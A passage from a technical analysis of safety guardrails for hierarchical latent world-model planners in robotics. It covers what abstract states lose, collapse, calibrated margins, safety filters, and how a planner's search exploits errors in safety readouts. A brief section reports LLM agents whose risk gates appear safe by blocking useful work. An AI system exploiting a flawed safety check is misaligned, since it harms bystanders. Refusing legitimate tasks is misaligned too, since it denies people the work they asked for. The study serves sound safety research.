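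The AntMaze robot's legs swing back and forth quickly. A period of 4 level-1 steps is 20 simulator steps, the length of one level-3 prediction. To predict the pose at the end of that time, the model would need the timing of the gait to within a fraction of a cycle. The robot's location changes much less over the same time.

### Other agents as distractors

Zhang and colleagues divide what a camera sees into three kinds of content. The background, such as the room, the lighting and the camera position, stays the same throughout an episode but differs between episodes. The foreground is whatever the agent's actions control, such as its own arm. Distractors, such as shadows and other agents, move unpredictably and independently of the agent's actions.

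The word "distractor" suits an analysis of what helps a robot reach its goal. In a kitchen, however, a child running past the robot counts as a distractor just as a flickering shadow does, because neither depends on the robot's commands and the model cannot predict either. The training objective does not take into account that the child can get hurt.

Some hazards don't fit this division well. If a person steps back when the robot advances, their movement depends partly on the robot's actions. A ceiling fan moves independently but predictably, and the analysis treats such objects like background. A pedestrian walking steadily along a pavement might therefore remain in an upper-level state for longer than a child who could dart off at any moment. Because training selects information by how predictable it is, the state may lose information a guardrail needs about some of the most dangerous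 hazards, which are dangerous because they are unpredictable.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, counts compression as a safety failure when it removes information needed to predict a hazard, even if enough remains to earn a good average reward or reconstruct the image. By this criterion, an abstract state can safely lose a shadow but not a child. High planning success in FourRoom doesn't show which kind of information was lost, because the independent dot was irrelevant to every task.

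### When the background crowds out everything else

Selective abstraction affects the upper levels. On varied recordings, the same preference for predictable content can ruin level 1 as well.

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of JEPA on simple 17-frame videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The models received the dot's movements as actions. Both learned to ignore the noise and track the dot when the noise changed in every frame, but they encoded the noise and lost the dot when the noise stayed fixed within a video.

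Suppose the encoder copies a few pixels of the fixed noise into its vector. The next frame contains the same noise, so the predictor is always right if it repeats its input. The noise differs between videos, so the vectors vary across the training batch and satisfy the loss term meant to prevent collapse. The model then gets a perfect training score without encoding anything about the dot. Zhang and colleagues call this slow-feature collapse.

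On DROID, where the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next, Zhang and colleagues encountered a failure in which a model can minimise its loss by giving each room its own vector and returning that vector for every frame. They prove that no term that depends only on the overall distribution of the vectors can rule this out, including SIGReg as they apply it. A model can assign vectors to rooms so that the vectors follow any desired distribution, including a bell curve, while each vector stays constant within its recording.

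Their theory shows that collapse is one of the best solutions, but others can be equally good, and the theory doesn't predict which one training will find. In practice, training found collapse. They ran fifteen models without further protection against collapse, and in the runs that trained long enough, only about 1 percent of the variation among latent states was within recordings, while the rest was between recordings.

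Zhang and colleagues replaced the actions in a rollout with actions from a different recording, and in all fifteen runs the predicted states eventually changed by less than 5 percent. A guardrail on such predictions would give nearly the same cost to every plan, so the planner could not use it to steer the robot away from anything, whatever function the engineers had written.

Cube did not have this problem because its background is fixed, so there is no scene identity to encode. Differences between episodes accounted for 28 percent of the variation in Cube's latent states and 75 percent in DROID's. A test in a single simulated room can therefore overstate how well a world model would encode moving objects after training on a thousand real kitchens. Sobal and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on dash-cam videos might similarly encode slowly drifting clouds instead of the behaviour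 of other road users. They stress that their own experiments used toy data.

### What inverse dynamics restores

Zhang and colleagues prevent the collapse on DROID by giving the encoder a second task. An additional network $I$ receives the latent states before and after a step and has to work out which action the robot took. Its error joins the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \frac{1}{d_a} \big\| I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \big\|^2$$

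Here $d_a$ is the number of components in the action. Researchers call this an inverse-dynamics term because the network infers the action from its result, the reverse of ordinary dynamics.

If the encoder returns the same vector for every frame of a recording, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ contain no information about the action, and $I$ can do no better than predict the average action. Zhang and colleagues scale the actions so that this prediction has an error of about 1, and at level 1 they multiply the term by 100. This collapse therefore adds about 100 to the loss, which the encoder can avoid only by representing the arm.

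Adding the term improved planning. One single-level model with it scored 31 percent for following the human operator's path, on a scale where staying still scores 0. A comparable model without it peaked at 8 percent and ended at −81 percent.

But the term only rewards encoding information about the robot's own actions. If the arm moves left while a person walks behind it, the arm's motion is enough to identify the command, so the term does not train the encoder to keep the person's position. Zhang and colleagues note that the term does not penalise keeping distractors either. Whether the encoder keeps information about a bystander depends on how much room is left in the vector and how predictable the bystander is.

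Sobal and colleagues tested almost exactly this case using videos of three dots. One dot followed the recorded actions, another moved independently, and the third stood still. A probe had to recover all three positions from the model's predictions over the length of the video. The errors below are fractions of the side length of the square in which the dots move.

| Training method | Controlled dot | Independent dot | Stationary dot |
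|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with a variance penalty | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the image | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training directly on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA mostly encoded the stationary dot. Inverse dynamics recovered the controlled dot, but its error for the independent one was 0.298, hardly better than guessing the centre. It also lost most of the information about the stationary dot, which could just as well have been a vase. (Zhang and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, give the chance level as 0.235. That figure is the error of an untrained network on the controlled dot, and the JEPA did worse than that.)

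Training directly on the positions still left an error of 0.180 for the independent dot. Some error is therefore unavoidable, because no model can predict the path of a dot that moves at random. The inverse-dynamics model had an error of 0.298, and the difference comes from available information that it did not keep.

Unlike H-JEPA, this experiment used tiny images and trained its model with inverse dynamics alone, with no other term to preserve the background. Zhang and colleagues combine inverse dynamics with SIGReg, and their DROID states clearly contain a great deal about the scene. The three-dot experiment shows what inverse dynamics can lose, but it doesn't measure how much a particular DROID model has lost.

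These researchers also count ignoring distractors as success. Sobal and colleagues write that the goal in the three-dot videos is to capture the controlled and stationary dots "while ignoring the random dot". Zhang and colleagues tried an alternative to inverse dynamics that needs no recorded actions and rewards change in the vectors over time. They looked for a setting strong enough to favour the arm over the background and weak enough to reject distractors, but none of the settings they tried produced good planning. A safety engineer would consider rejecting distractors a defect, at least when the distractor was a person.

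### Which rules an upper level could still check

The results suggest that whether an upper-level guardrail can enforce a rule depends more on the rule's content than on its importance. For example, a hospital might forbid a delivery robot to enter the operating area. The robot's own location stayed recoverable at every level in the navigation tests, so a guardrail at level 3 may have enough information to enforce this rule. A rule against coming within a metre of a running child also requires the child's position, which the upper state may not contain. The guardrail could then only allow or block the whole corridor, whether or not a child is there.

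Even checking the operating-area rule requires more than the robot's coordinates if the forbidden area changes daily. Similarly, each door in FourRoom is randomly open or closed at the start of an episode. A closed door stays closed until the episode ends, so the upper levels might well retain that information, but the published probes cover only the positions of the two dots.

Guardrails can also depend on the robot's own body. A guardrail against falling over needs the tilt of the torso, which is part of the body state that faded in AntMaze. A humanoid's upper level could represent the robot's position accurately but no longer represent whether it is about to fall onto someone.

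The FourRoom results don't test a hazard, because the two dots cannot collide. If a collision could stop the controlled dot, the second dot's position would help predict where the controlled dot ends up, so training would encourage the encoder to keep that position. The probes might then perform better than they did.

The training objective would do little to preserve information about harm that barely affects the robot. A heavy robot that knocks over a vase continues along much the same path, so its future location is nearly as predictable without information about the vase as with it. The same applies to a robot arm that bruises a hand without slowing down. The objective would favour keeping information about obstacles that can stop the robot over information about such fragile things.

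### Leaving fast hazards to level 1

A defender of the hierarchy can accept all this and assign each hazard to the level that can represent it. Level 3 would keep the robot out of the operating area, and level 1 would keep it away from the child. The FourRoom results support this division, because the independent dot was easiest to recover at level 1. Frequent replanning also gives level 1 fresh images.

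*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), a safety system for a single-level JEPA planner, fits this approach. One model predicts the relative motion from the world model's imagined rollouts. Another locates the unsafe areas in the current image, so the predicted states don't have to preserve them. A shield then checks candidate plans against physical limits. The planner succeeded in 82 to 99 percent of trials across three evaluations, with no observed violations.

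The first drawback of this division is that level 1 plans only a short way ahead. In H-JEPA, while an upper level is active, level 1 plans two of its own steps, or ten simulator steps. Li and colleagues describe this as a short bridge to the next subgoal. Suppose a delivery cart travels at 4 metres per second and can slow down by 0.8 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If level 1 plans 2 seconds ahead, its plan covers only the next 8 metres, and by the time it predicts a collision, braking alone can't prevent it. Engineers could lower the speed limit or have level 1 plan further ahead, but planning further ahead brings back the growing errors and compute-heavy search that the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

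Level 1 also has to represent the hazard, but it may not. Zhang and colleagues train all levels together in their main experiments, so the upper levels' prediction errors also adjust the level-1 encoder. This could lead level 1 to drop information that the upper levels can't predict. They sometimes train level 1 alone and freeze it before adding level 2, which would remove that effect. Even then, level 1 would still tend to encode the background in varied recordings, and the inverse-dynamics term would not encourage it to encode bystanders.

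The upper levels would still choose subgoals without accounting for people who might be in the way. A planner might send a robot through a school corridor at the end of every lesson because the corridor is the shortest route. Level 1 would then have to avoid hundreds of children whom the robot would not have met on a slightly longer route.

### Training upper levels to keep hazards

Alternatively, engineers can make the upper levels retain information about hazards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses a visual navigation task to compare three ways to add safety labels to a world model: fitting a readout to the frozen latent states, adding the labels to the world model's training loss, or training a separate encoder on the labels and placing it beside the model. The comparison concerns safety filters, which block unsafe actions, but the same options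 exist for an upper-level guardrail.

A readout on frozen states is the cheapest option and leaves the planner unchanged, but it does not help if the dot is gone.

Adding labels to the training loss pushes the encoder to keep information about the dot. But someone has to produce the labels, and they have to cover the hazards that matter, including rare ones. A model trained on labelled collisions with people might still lose information about glass doors. Adding labels would also affect planning, because the planner measures distance to the goal in the same representation space.

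That effect was large in AntMaze, where Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the shared-space planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* on the same data. H-JEPA with three levels succeeded nearly twice as often as that planner. In a space that contains every leg joint, two visits to the same spot look different whenever the legs are in different positions, so the planner works to match a pose that the task doesn't require. In FourRoom, the two designs performed about equally well. The comparison can't show exactly how much keeping hazards hurts performance, because training the upper levels also changes the shared space and may remove some of its detail.

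A separate safety encoder would leave the planner's distances unchanged. But a guardrail on a subgoal has to evaluate future states, so the safety encoder would need its own predictor at the upper level's stride. Engineers would then have to train and check a second world model.

Training the model to reconstruct the image also helps retain detail without safety labels. In the three-dot videos, it preserved almost as much information about the independent dot as training directly on the positions did. However, it would reintroduce the drawback that led LeCun to reject image prediction, and the learned state could still omit small but important objects, because they occupy few pixels and contribute little to the reconstruction error.

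Keeping a hazard in the state also does not make it predictable. Suppose a person stands 1 metre from the west wall of a hall 10 metres wide and behaves like the second dot. Over one level-4 step, they have a 68 percent chance of jumping to a random place and a 32 percent chance of staying put. A predictor trained to minimise squared error would place them at $0.32 \times 1 + 0.68 \times 5 = 3.7$ metres from the wall. A guardrail at this position would protect an almost arbitrary spot and allow the robot to drive along the west wall, where the person is most likely to be.

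An upper level would do better to predict a risk than a position. It can predict fairly reliably that a school corridor will be full at the end of a lesson, but not where a particular child will be in five minutes. The expected number of people in each corridor, for example, changes slowly enough for an upper level to keep, and a guardrail cost could use it to favour a quieter route. Level 1 would still have to avoid the children who are there.

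## Turning a safety rule into a cost on learned states

Suppose a latent state contains the distance between a robot arm and the nearest person. An engineer who wants to keep the arm at least half a metre away still can't read this distance from a single number in the vector, because training spreads information across the vector in whatever way helps prediction. The engineer has to train a readout and use its output in the formula for the guardrail cost. This guardrail is only partly hardwired, because its formula can stay fixed but its input comes from trained networks.

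### A fixed formula with a learned input

If the readout $r$ estimates the distance in metres, the guardrail cost could be

$$G(z) = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - r(z)\big)$$

The cost is zero when the readout returns half a metre or more, and it rises as the arm gets closer. Training cannot change the 0.5 or the shape of the formula, so this part is as immutable as LeCun wanted. But $r$ was learned from labelled examples, and $z$ comes from the encoder and predictor.

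Retraining can change $z$ a great deal without making the world model any worse. The training loss of Maes and colleagues depends on the distances between latent vectors and on the overall shape of their distribution. Applying the same rotation to every vector, and adjusting the predictor to match, therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Two equally good training runs can produce latent spaces rotated relative to each other.

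In a two-dimensional latent space, the readout $r(z) = 2 + z_1$ could estimate a person's distance from the arm in metres. If a person 0.3 metres away has the latent state (−1.7, 0.4), the readout returns 0.3 and the cost is 0.2. A second training run might produce the same space rotated by 90 degrees, so that the same scene has the latent state (0.4, 1.7). The old readout would then return 2.4 metres, and the cost would drop to zero even though the person is still within reach of the arm. Continued training from the old weights would probably move the vectors less, but the readout's output would then drift gradually, which is harder to notice.

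Freezing the encoder and predictor prevents this, but the robot then can't improve its world model after deployment. Otherwise, engineers have to refit the readout after every update. They could also run the guardrail on a fixed set of labelled images each time, which would catch the rotation in the example immediately but would miss new errors in scenes unlike those in the set.

### Where the labels come from

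Simulators supply most of the labels in the published work. For JEPA-Shield, Kim and colleagues recorded a simulated vehicle's true position and marked the unsafe areas in each image across 12,400 to 13,000 training episodes per environment. For *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) arranged simulated scenes to obey or break a rule and rendered an image of each, producing equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Simulation provides examples of violations without real damage, but it works only for rules that the simulator can evaluate.

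Sensors can also supply labels. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, calculated the distance to the nearest hazard from the readings of a simulated robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light. The method needs recordings that include violations. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, also require failed attempts in the training data for their readouts, which estimate the risk of colliding, getting stuck or failing the task.

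A sensor used for labelling may measure something that the deployed robot cannot observe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this with a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The rule was to keep the wax below 72 °C, and an infrared camera supplied the labels. A safety system with infrared images as an input lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that received only ordinary colour images failed in 85 percent of its trials.

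The problem with the colour images would have been hard to spot from accuracy alone. A simple readout of these images classified 87 percent of the test cases correctly, but most of the test cases were safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was only 63 percent, and guessing would score 50. By an information-theoretic estimate, the colour images removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 percent for the infrared images.

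The researchers then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its safety system lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the colour images contained no more information about the temperature than before, so the system had not learned to detect when the wax was hot. It lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often much earlier than necessary.

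### Penalties compared with shields

These systems were tested on different tasks, so their results can be compared only within each task. SLS² is Nath and colleagues' planner, and the latent safety filter is an earlier method they ran for comparison.

| Safety check | Test | Trials with a violation | Trials that succeeded safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | Parking a car, a tractor with trailer, and a car in a photorealistic scene | 0%, 0%, 0% | 84.4%, 82.3%, 99.0% |
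| Penalty on a clearance readout | The same three tasks | 36.5%, 41.7%, 12.5% | 29.2%, 35.4%, 57.3% |
| SLS² | Moving a jointed arm, a cube and a rope in simulation | 0%, 5.7%, 0% | 100%, 94.3%, 88.6% |
| Latent safety filter | The same three tasks | 0%, 100%, 62.9% | 100%, 0%, 37.1% |
| Younger's planner | Two simulated navigation tasks | 21% | Measured by reward |

The second row is closest to the guardrail cost LeCun describes. A readout estimated the vehicle's clearance from obstacles along each predicted trajectory, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a negative estimate. Violations still occurred in more than a third of the trials with the simpler graphics. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted states and in the readout, and add that a finite penalty does not certify that a plan is safe. They did not run the same planner without the penalty,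 so the result doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

JEPA-Shield forecasts motion over 4.8 to 6.4 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. It uses ordinary geometry to place the vehicle's outline, enlarged by a safety margin, on the map of unsafe areas, rather than relying on a single learned safety score. For the tractor, it also checks the trailer's angle, because the trailer must not fold against the tractor.

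For each candidate plan, the shield keeps the longest opening part after which the vehicle could still brake to a stop without breaking a rule, and replaces the rest with braking. The planner averages the best candidates into a new proposal, which can be unsafe even if every candidate was safe, so the shield also checks the final plan.

With the shield removed, 34.4 percent of the tractor trials had a violation, and the success rate fell from 82.3 to 60.4 percent. Without the enlarged outlines, the success rate was 72.9 percent, and violations returned in both tasks with simple graphics. The safety checks therefore also raised the success rate here, although such checks often make a robot less useful.

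The complete system had no violations in 288 trials. If those trials were independent draws from one population, the true violation rate would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But all the trials were in simulation, and the shield relies on obstacles staying still for the whole planning period, which would not hold if a child ran behind the reversing trailer.

The JEPA-Shield paper cites other systems that calibrate their safety checks only as related work. Its experiments compare the method with planners without this calibration and with two networks that map images to actions. One of these networks, a large pretrained model fine-tuned for the task, parked the car in every trial that replayed a training situation. In new situations, it succeeded in 15.6 percent of trials and had a violation in 77.1 percent.

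### Filters that look past the planning horizon

A latent safety filter, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, doesn't choose the plan. Another controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it if it would leave the robot without a safe way to continue. The filter starts from a readout $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning then fits a second function:

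$$Q(z, a) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \max_{a'} Q(z', a') \Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state after action $a$. $Q$ is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. For example, if the scores along the safest path are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, $Q$ is 0.3. The filter accepts the proposed action if its $Q$ value is above a threshold (0.3 in the wax experiment), and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q$ value.

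Using $Q$ addresses a weakness of a cost on individual states. When a delivery cart is clear of every obstacle but moving too fast to stop in time, $\ell$ is positive but $Q$ can be negative. However, $Q$ is another learned function, much like the critic in LeCun's 2022 design, and its errors add to those of the readout and the world model.

In tests by Nath and colleagues, the filter's results varied widely by task. It always kept the jointed arm within its permitted angles, but in the cube task it never kept the gripper below the required 9 centimetres. With the rope, 62.9 percent of the filtered trials had a violation, compared with 45.7 percent when the planner had no safety check. The researchers found that the filter's value function did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. The filter was a rival to their own method, tested on about 35 trials per task, and its inventors might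 have tuned it better. Still, the rope result shows that a badly fitted safety function can be worse than none.

Nath and colleagues list several later extensions meant to make the filters more dependable by detecting unfamiliar states, calibrating the threshold or training the safety function together with the world model. Another method in their comparison treats the behaviour of expert demonstrators as the safe region and steers back towards it. It broke the rule in every trial with the arm and the cube, probably because the demonstrators were not following the rule themselves, so staying close to their behaviour did not enforce it.

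### Calibrating a margin

A readout will sometimes overestimate the distance to a person, so a careful engineer adds a margin. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing its size from the errors on examples that played no part in training. For the half-metre rule, it could work like this:

1. Train the readout, then freeze it together with the world model.
2. Collect 99 new situations, each with a plan that the robot carries out.
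3. For each one, subtract the true distance from the predicted distance. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
5. For an error rate of 10 percent, take the error with rank $\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$ as the margin.
6. Accept a plan only if its predicted distance is at least 0.5 metres plus the margin.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.12 metres, the robot accepts plans with a predicted distance of at least 0.62 metres.

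Suppose the next situation comes from the same source as the other 99, so that the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This holds even if the readout is inaccurate or the errors don't follow a bell curve, but an inaccurate readout produces a large margin, which makes the robot reject many safe plans.

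The 90 percent is an average over situations and possible sets of calibration examples. For a particular set of 99 examples, the true figure usually lies between about 84 and 95 percent. The guardrail can also fail for an entire group while the overall error rate stays below 10 percent. This can happen if one person in twenty crouches and the readout always badly overestimates the distance to crouching people.

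Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested a calibrated threshold on a real robot that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice. The rule was not to spill more than five grains. One world model used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the movements that then caused one.

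The researchers calibrated on 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12 percent of spilling movements. The camera-only system then had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2 percent, while the system with touch could continue up to 24 percent. In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, both systems spilled in 14 percent, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only system allowed it in 18 percent of trials and the system with touch in 60 percent. Calibration made the two systems about equally safe, but the camera-only system refused many more harmless pours.

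A plan with many steps needs a guarantee that covers all of them together, so Nath and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of steps. If the permitted rate is 10 percent for 20 steps, each step gets 0.5 percent. With only 99 examples, the method would then have to set the margin from the error ranked 100th, which doesn't exist. It sets the margin to infinity instead, and the planner can accept nothing. Avoiding this would take at least 199 examples.

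JEPA-Shield instead rescales errors at different times and in different coordinates, then records the largest one along each example's trajectory. With 1,000 examples and an error rate of 5 percent, it sets the margin from the 951st smallest of these recorded errors. The margin covers the whole trajectory at once, but only for errors in the predicted motion. It doesn't protect against a parked car being overlooked by the network that marks unsafe areas.

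SLS² handles prediction errors and readout errors separately. It surrounds each predicted latent state with a region large enough to contain the likely prediction errors, and calculates how these regions grow over time, allowing for the robot's course corrections. The whole region has to pass the safety readout, which has its own calibrated threshold. On the cube task, the planner had violations in 5.7 percent of trials with the regions and at least 69 percent without them. The theorem behind the method guarantees, with the chosen probability, that the true latent state stays inside the regions, but it doesn't cover cases where the readout mistakes an unsafe state for a safe one.

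### What a search does to the guarantee

In the rice experiment, a fixed controller proposed one movement at a time and the safety system accepted or rejected it. The calibration examples came from the same controller, so the exchangeability assumption was plausible. A planner that searches compares many candidates and chooses one because its predictions look favourable, so its choice is no longer a typical example.

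Suppose a planner considers 800 candidate plans, of which 400 are unsafe, and the guardrail misses each unsafe plan independently with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 0.98$$

On average, four unsafe plans pass. Whether the robot carries one out depends on the task cost. If 396 safe plans also pass and the task cost is unrelated to safety, the planner picks an unsafe plan about 1 percent of the time. If the unsafe plans are shortcuts that all beat the safe ones on task cost, it picks one 98 percent of the time. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a guardrail that misses only about one unsafe plan in 40,000.

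Real errors aren't independent, since similar plans lead to similar latent states. If the 400 unsafe plans formed ten groups of 40 and the guardrail caught or missed each group as a whole, the chance of missing at least one plan would fall to just under 10 percent. But a planner that refines its search in several rounds would draw more and more candidates from a missed group. It would also tend to repeat the mistake whenever it plans again from a similar scene.

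Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once. To apply it to the plan that the search returns, they have to assume that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Those examples used recorded actions by experts and controllers, while the planner examines 960 to 3,840 candidates per decision. The calibration theorem therefore doesn't explain why no violation followed, though braking and frequent replanning may.

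Li and colleagues found that a planner lowered its task cost partly by exploiting errors in H-JEPA's world model. Younger's experiments come closer to showing that planners also exploit errors in a safety check, but the evidence is mixed. Younger gave two sampling planners 128 times as many candidates, which should have helped them find safer plans. But on the easier navigation task, the share of trials with a violation rose from 18 to 26 percent for the cross-entropy method and from 23 to 24 percent for the other planner. Each percentage comes from 120 trials, so even the larger increase could be chance. On the harder task, the rates hardly changed.

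Younger also checked whether a planner that follows gradients exploits the model more than one that samples. For each plan, the study compared the predicted reward with the reward the robot then received. Every planner overestimated reward by about 2 units, and the gradient-based planner was no worse than the others. Part of this overestimate comes from how the model learned to estimate long-term reward. The test also measured errors in predicted reward, and two planning methods that overestimate reward equally could still differ in how they exploit a safety readout.

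### Remedies for exploitation

One way to limit exploitation is to keep the search close to the latent states in the calibration data. SLS² fits an ellipsoid around those states and rejects plans whose error regions extend outside it. Without the error regions, the ellipsoid limit did not consistently reduce violations, which fell from 75 to 69 percent with the cube but rose from 22 to 31 percent with the rope. A latent state inside the ellipsoid can still be unsafe, and the safety readout can be wrong about it.

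Younger limits how sensitive the networks are. In the main experiments, moving a latent state by some distance can change the output of the safety readout by at most 1.5 times that distance. If the world model misplaces a state by 0.1, the estimated distance to a hazard shifts by at most 15 centimetres. The limit therefore helps convert errors in latent space into physical ones, which sound checks on latent states otherwise have no way to do. However, it doesn't limit the readout's error on the correct state, and engineers still need a bound on the prediction error. In the experiments, the limit also let the gradient-based search finish more often within its permitted number of rounds.

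The planner uses this readout in a constraint called a barrier. If $h$ is the estimated distance to the nearest hazard minus a chosen buffer, every step must satisfy

$$h(z_{t+1}) \geq 0.95\, h(z_t)$$

A robot with one metre to spare before a hazard may use up at most 5 centimetres of it in the next step, and must still have 60 centimetres after ten steps. This constraint slows the robot's approach, whereas a penalty that begins at the hazard's edge has no effect until the robot gets there. The planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it a little at a time by repeatedly replacing the nonlinear problem with a simpler one that a standard solver can handle.

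In the main comparison, this planner had violations in 21 percent of trials, against 25 percent for each of two sampling planners with the same computing time. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared across all six world models that Younger trained for this planning horizon. Without the sampled starting plan, its violation rate was 58 percent. So solving the constrained problem more precisely did not make the robot reliably safer.

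Between 93 and 98 percent of these violations followed a plan that the readout had already marked as breaking the constraint, so the readout was not their main cause. The planner had found nothing better nearby and, with no fallback, carried out the plan anyway. On the easier task, adding a half-metre buffer cut violations from 57 to 7 percent. On the more crowded task, a small buffer cut them from 37 to 13 percent, but at half a metre they rose to 43 percent, and the planner often found no plan that met the constraint.

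Zhong and colleagues give the robot such a fallback. If no candidate plan is permissible, the robot brakes, tries backing up to an earlier position, searches again with more candidates, and finally calls a human operator. The learned risk estimates only rank the plans. A separate program uses the robot's shape, joint limits and braking distance to determine which plans are permissible, and the world model's estimates cannot override it.

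This arrangement makes errors in the risk readout less serious. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, calibration and ranking reduced the share of collisions that the readout missed from 21 to 14 percent. The system compares only 8 or 16 candidates at a time, but even at the lower rate, if four of eight candidates led to a collision, the readout would have a 45 percent chance of missing at least one, assuming independent errors. Over 600 trials, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the fixed check alone. The fixed check can also miss collisions, for example when a load changes the robot's shape or the sensors don't detect an obstacle.

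Engineers could also calibrate on sets of candidates instead of single plans. They would run the search in 99 simulated situations, carry out all 800 candidates in each, and record the largest error in each set. A margin equal to the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors would have a 90 percent chance of covering all the candidates in a new situation, however the planner chose among them. This would take 79,200 simulated runs and would probably produce a much larger margin. Calibration would also have to use the same search procedure as the deployed robot, since a different one would generate different candidates.

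A second readout could check the plan the first one accepts. If each missed 1 percent of unsafe plans and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 400 unsafe plans passed both would be about 4 percent. But their errors are unlikely to be independent if both readouts receive the same latent state, because both lack whatever information the encoder has dropped. A separate sensor would be a better second check than a second network that reads the same latent state.

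### Predicted risks in language-model agents

Language-model agents face a related problem when they use predicted consequences to decide whether an action is safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested four models on office workflows and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, with optional access to them, or with a gate that blocked actions whose predicted risk was too high. The predictions were text, so the study provides no direct evidence about latent vectors.

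Relying more on predictions did not steadily improve the agents' safety. In the office workflows, the gate raised the safety score of all four models, but optional predictions lowered it for two. In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one model, from 20 to 33 percent, and lowered it for the other three. The gate also used more than six times as much text processing in the office workflows.

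Zhao and colleagues measured how well the models forecast risk up to six actions ahead. Overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable at longer horizons, while the share of risky actions that a model detected dropped after the first action, though not in every model. Accuracy can stay stable while detection falls because most actions are harmless. If 5 percent were risky, a model that never gave a warning would be 95 percent accurate.

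In another test, the researchers reversed the risk signal that one agent and its gate received. The safety score rose to 90 out of 100, but the task completion score fell to 14. A guard can thus look safe because it stops the agent from getting anything done, so violation rates should be reported together with success rates.

### Checks at a single level

None of the robot systems in this section checks subgoals at more than one level. Each has a single world model and applies its safety check to states at that model's time step, with no upper level that proposes subgoals for a readout to evaluate. JEPA-Shield forecasts several seconds ahead, but it does so with many short predictions in one latent space.

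Adding a level would require another readout, or at least another calibration, because a coarse predictor makes different errors from a fine one. Calibration examples would also be harder to collect, since an hour of recordings contains 18,000 steps of 0.2 seconds but only 900 steps of 4 seconds. Neighbouring steps are also too similar to count as independent examples.

The labels would also go out of date whenever the behaviour of level 1 changed. A subgoal beside a glass table might be safe in 98 of 100 recordings because the level-1 controller moved the robot slowly and carefully. If the developers later replace this controller with a faster one, the subgoal's vector, the upper readout and the readout's margin all stay the same, but the old recordings no longer show how often the robot will hit the table.

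## Whether safe subgoals add up to a safe path

Even if every level of a planner had a guardrail that assigned the right cost to every state, with no errors from encoders, predictors or readouts, the robot could still do harm. The planner could pick an unsafe subgoal because it lowers the task cost enough to outweigh the guardrail cost, or harm could occur between two safe predicted states. The levels could also disagree about a subgoal and leave the robot stuck. In his 2024 slides, LeCun calls planning with a world model "identical" to model predictive control, so control engineers' methods for these problems apply to his design.

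### How large the weight has to be

Suppose level 2 compares two subgoals. The safe one has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 2. If the guardrail's weight is $\lambda$, the totals are 4 and $1 + 2\lambda$. With a weight of 1, the unsafe subgoal wins by 3 to 4. The two tie at a weight of 1.5, and the safe subgoal wins at any higher weight. In general, the safe option wins only if

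$$\lambda > \frac{C_{\text{safe}} - C_{\text{unsafe}}}{G_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $C$ is the task cost and $G$ the guardrail cost. If the unsafe subgoal had a guardrail cost of only 0.1 and saved the same 3 units, the weight would have to exceed 30.

Whether a finite weight can rule out tiny violations depends on the shape of the guardrail cost. Suppose a robot arm must stay at least half a metre away from a person, and every metre it moves closer reduces the task cost by 3. If the guardrail cost rises by 1 for every metre inside the limit, any weight above 3 makes intrusion increase the total cost, so the best plan stops at exactly half a metre. If the guardrail cost is instead the square of the intrusion $d$, the planner minimises $\lambda d^2 - 3d$, where $\lambda$ is the weight, and the best plan has $d = 3/(2\lambda)$. The arm intrudes by 5 centimetres at a weight of 30 and by 5 millimetres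 at a weight of 300, but no finite weight reduces the intrusion to zero.

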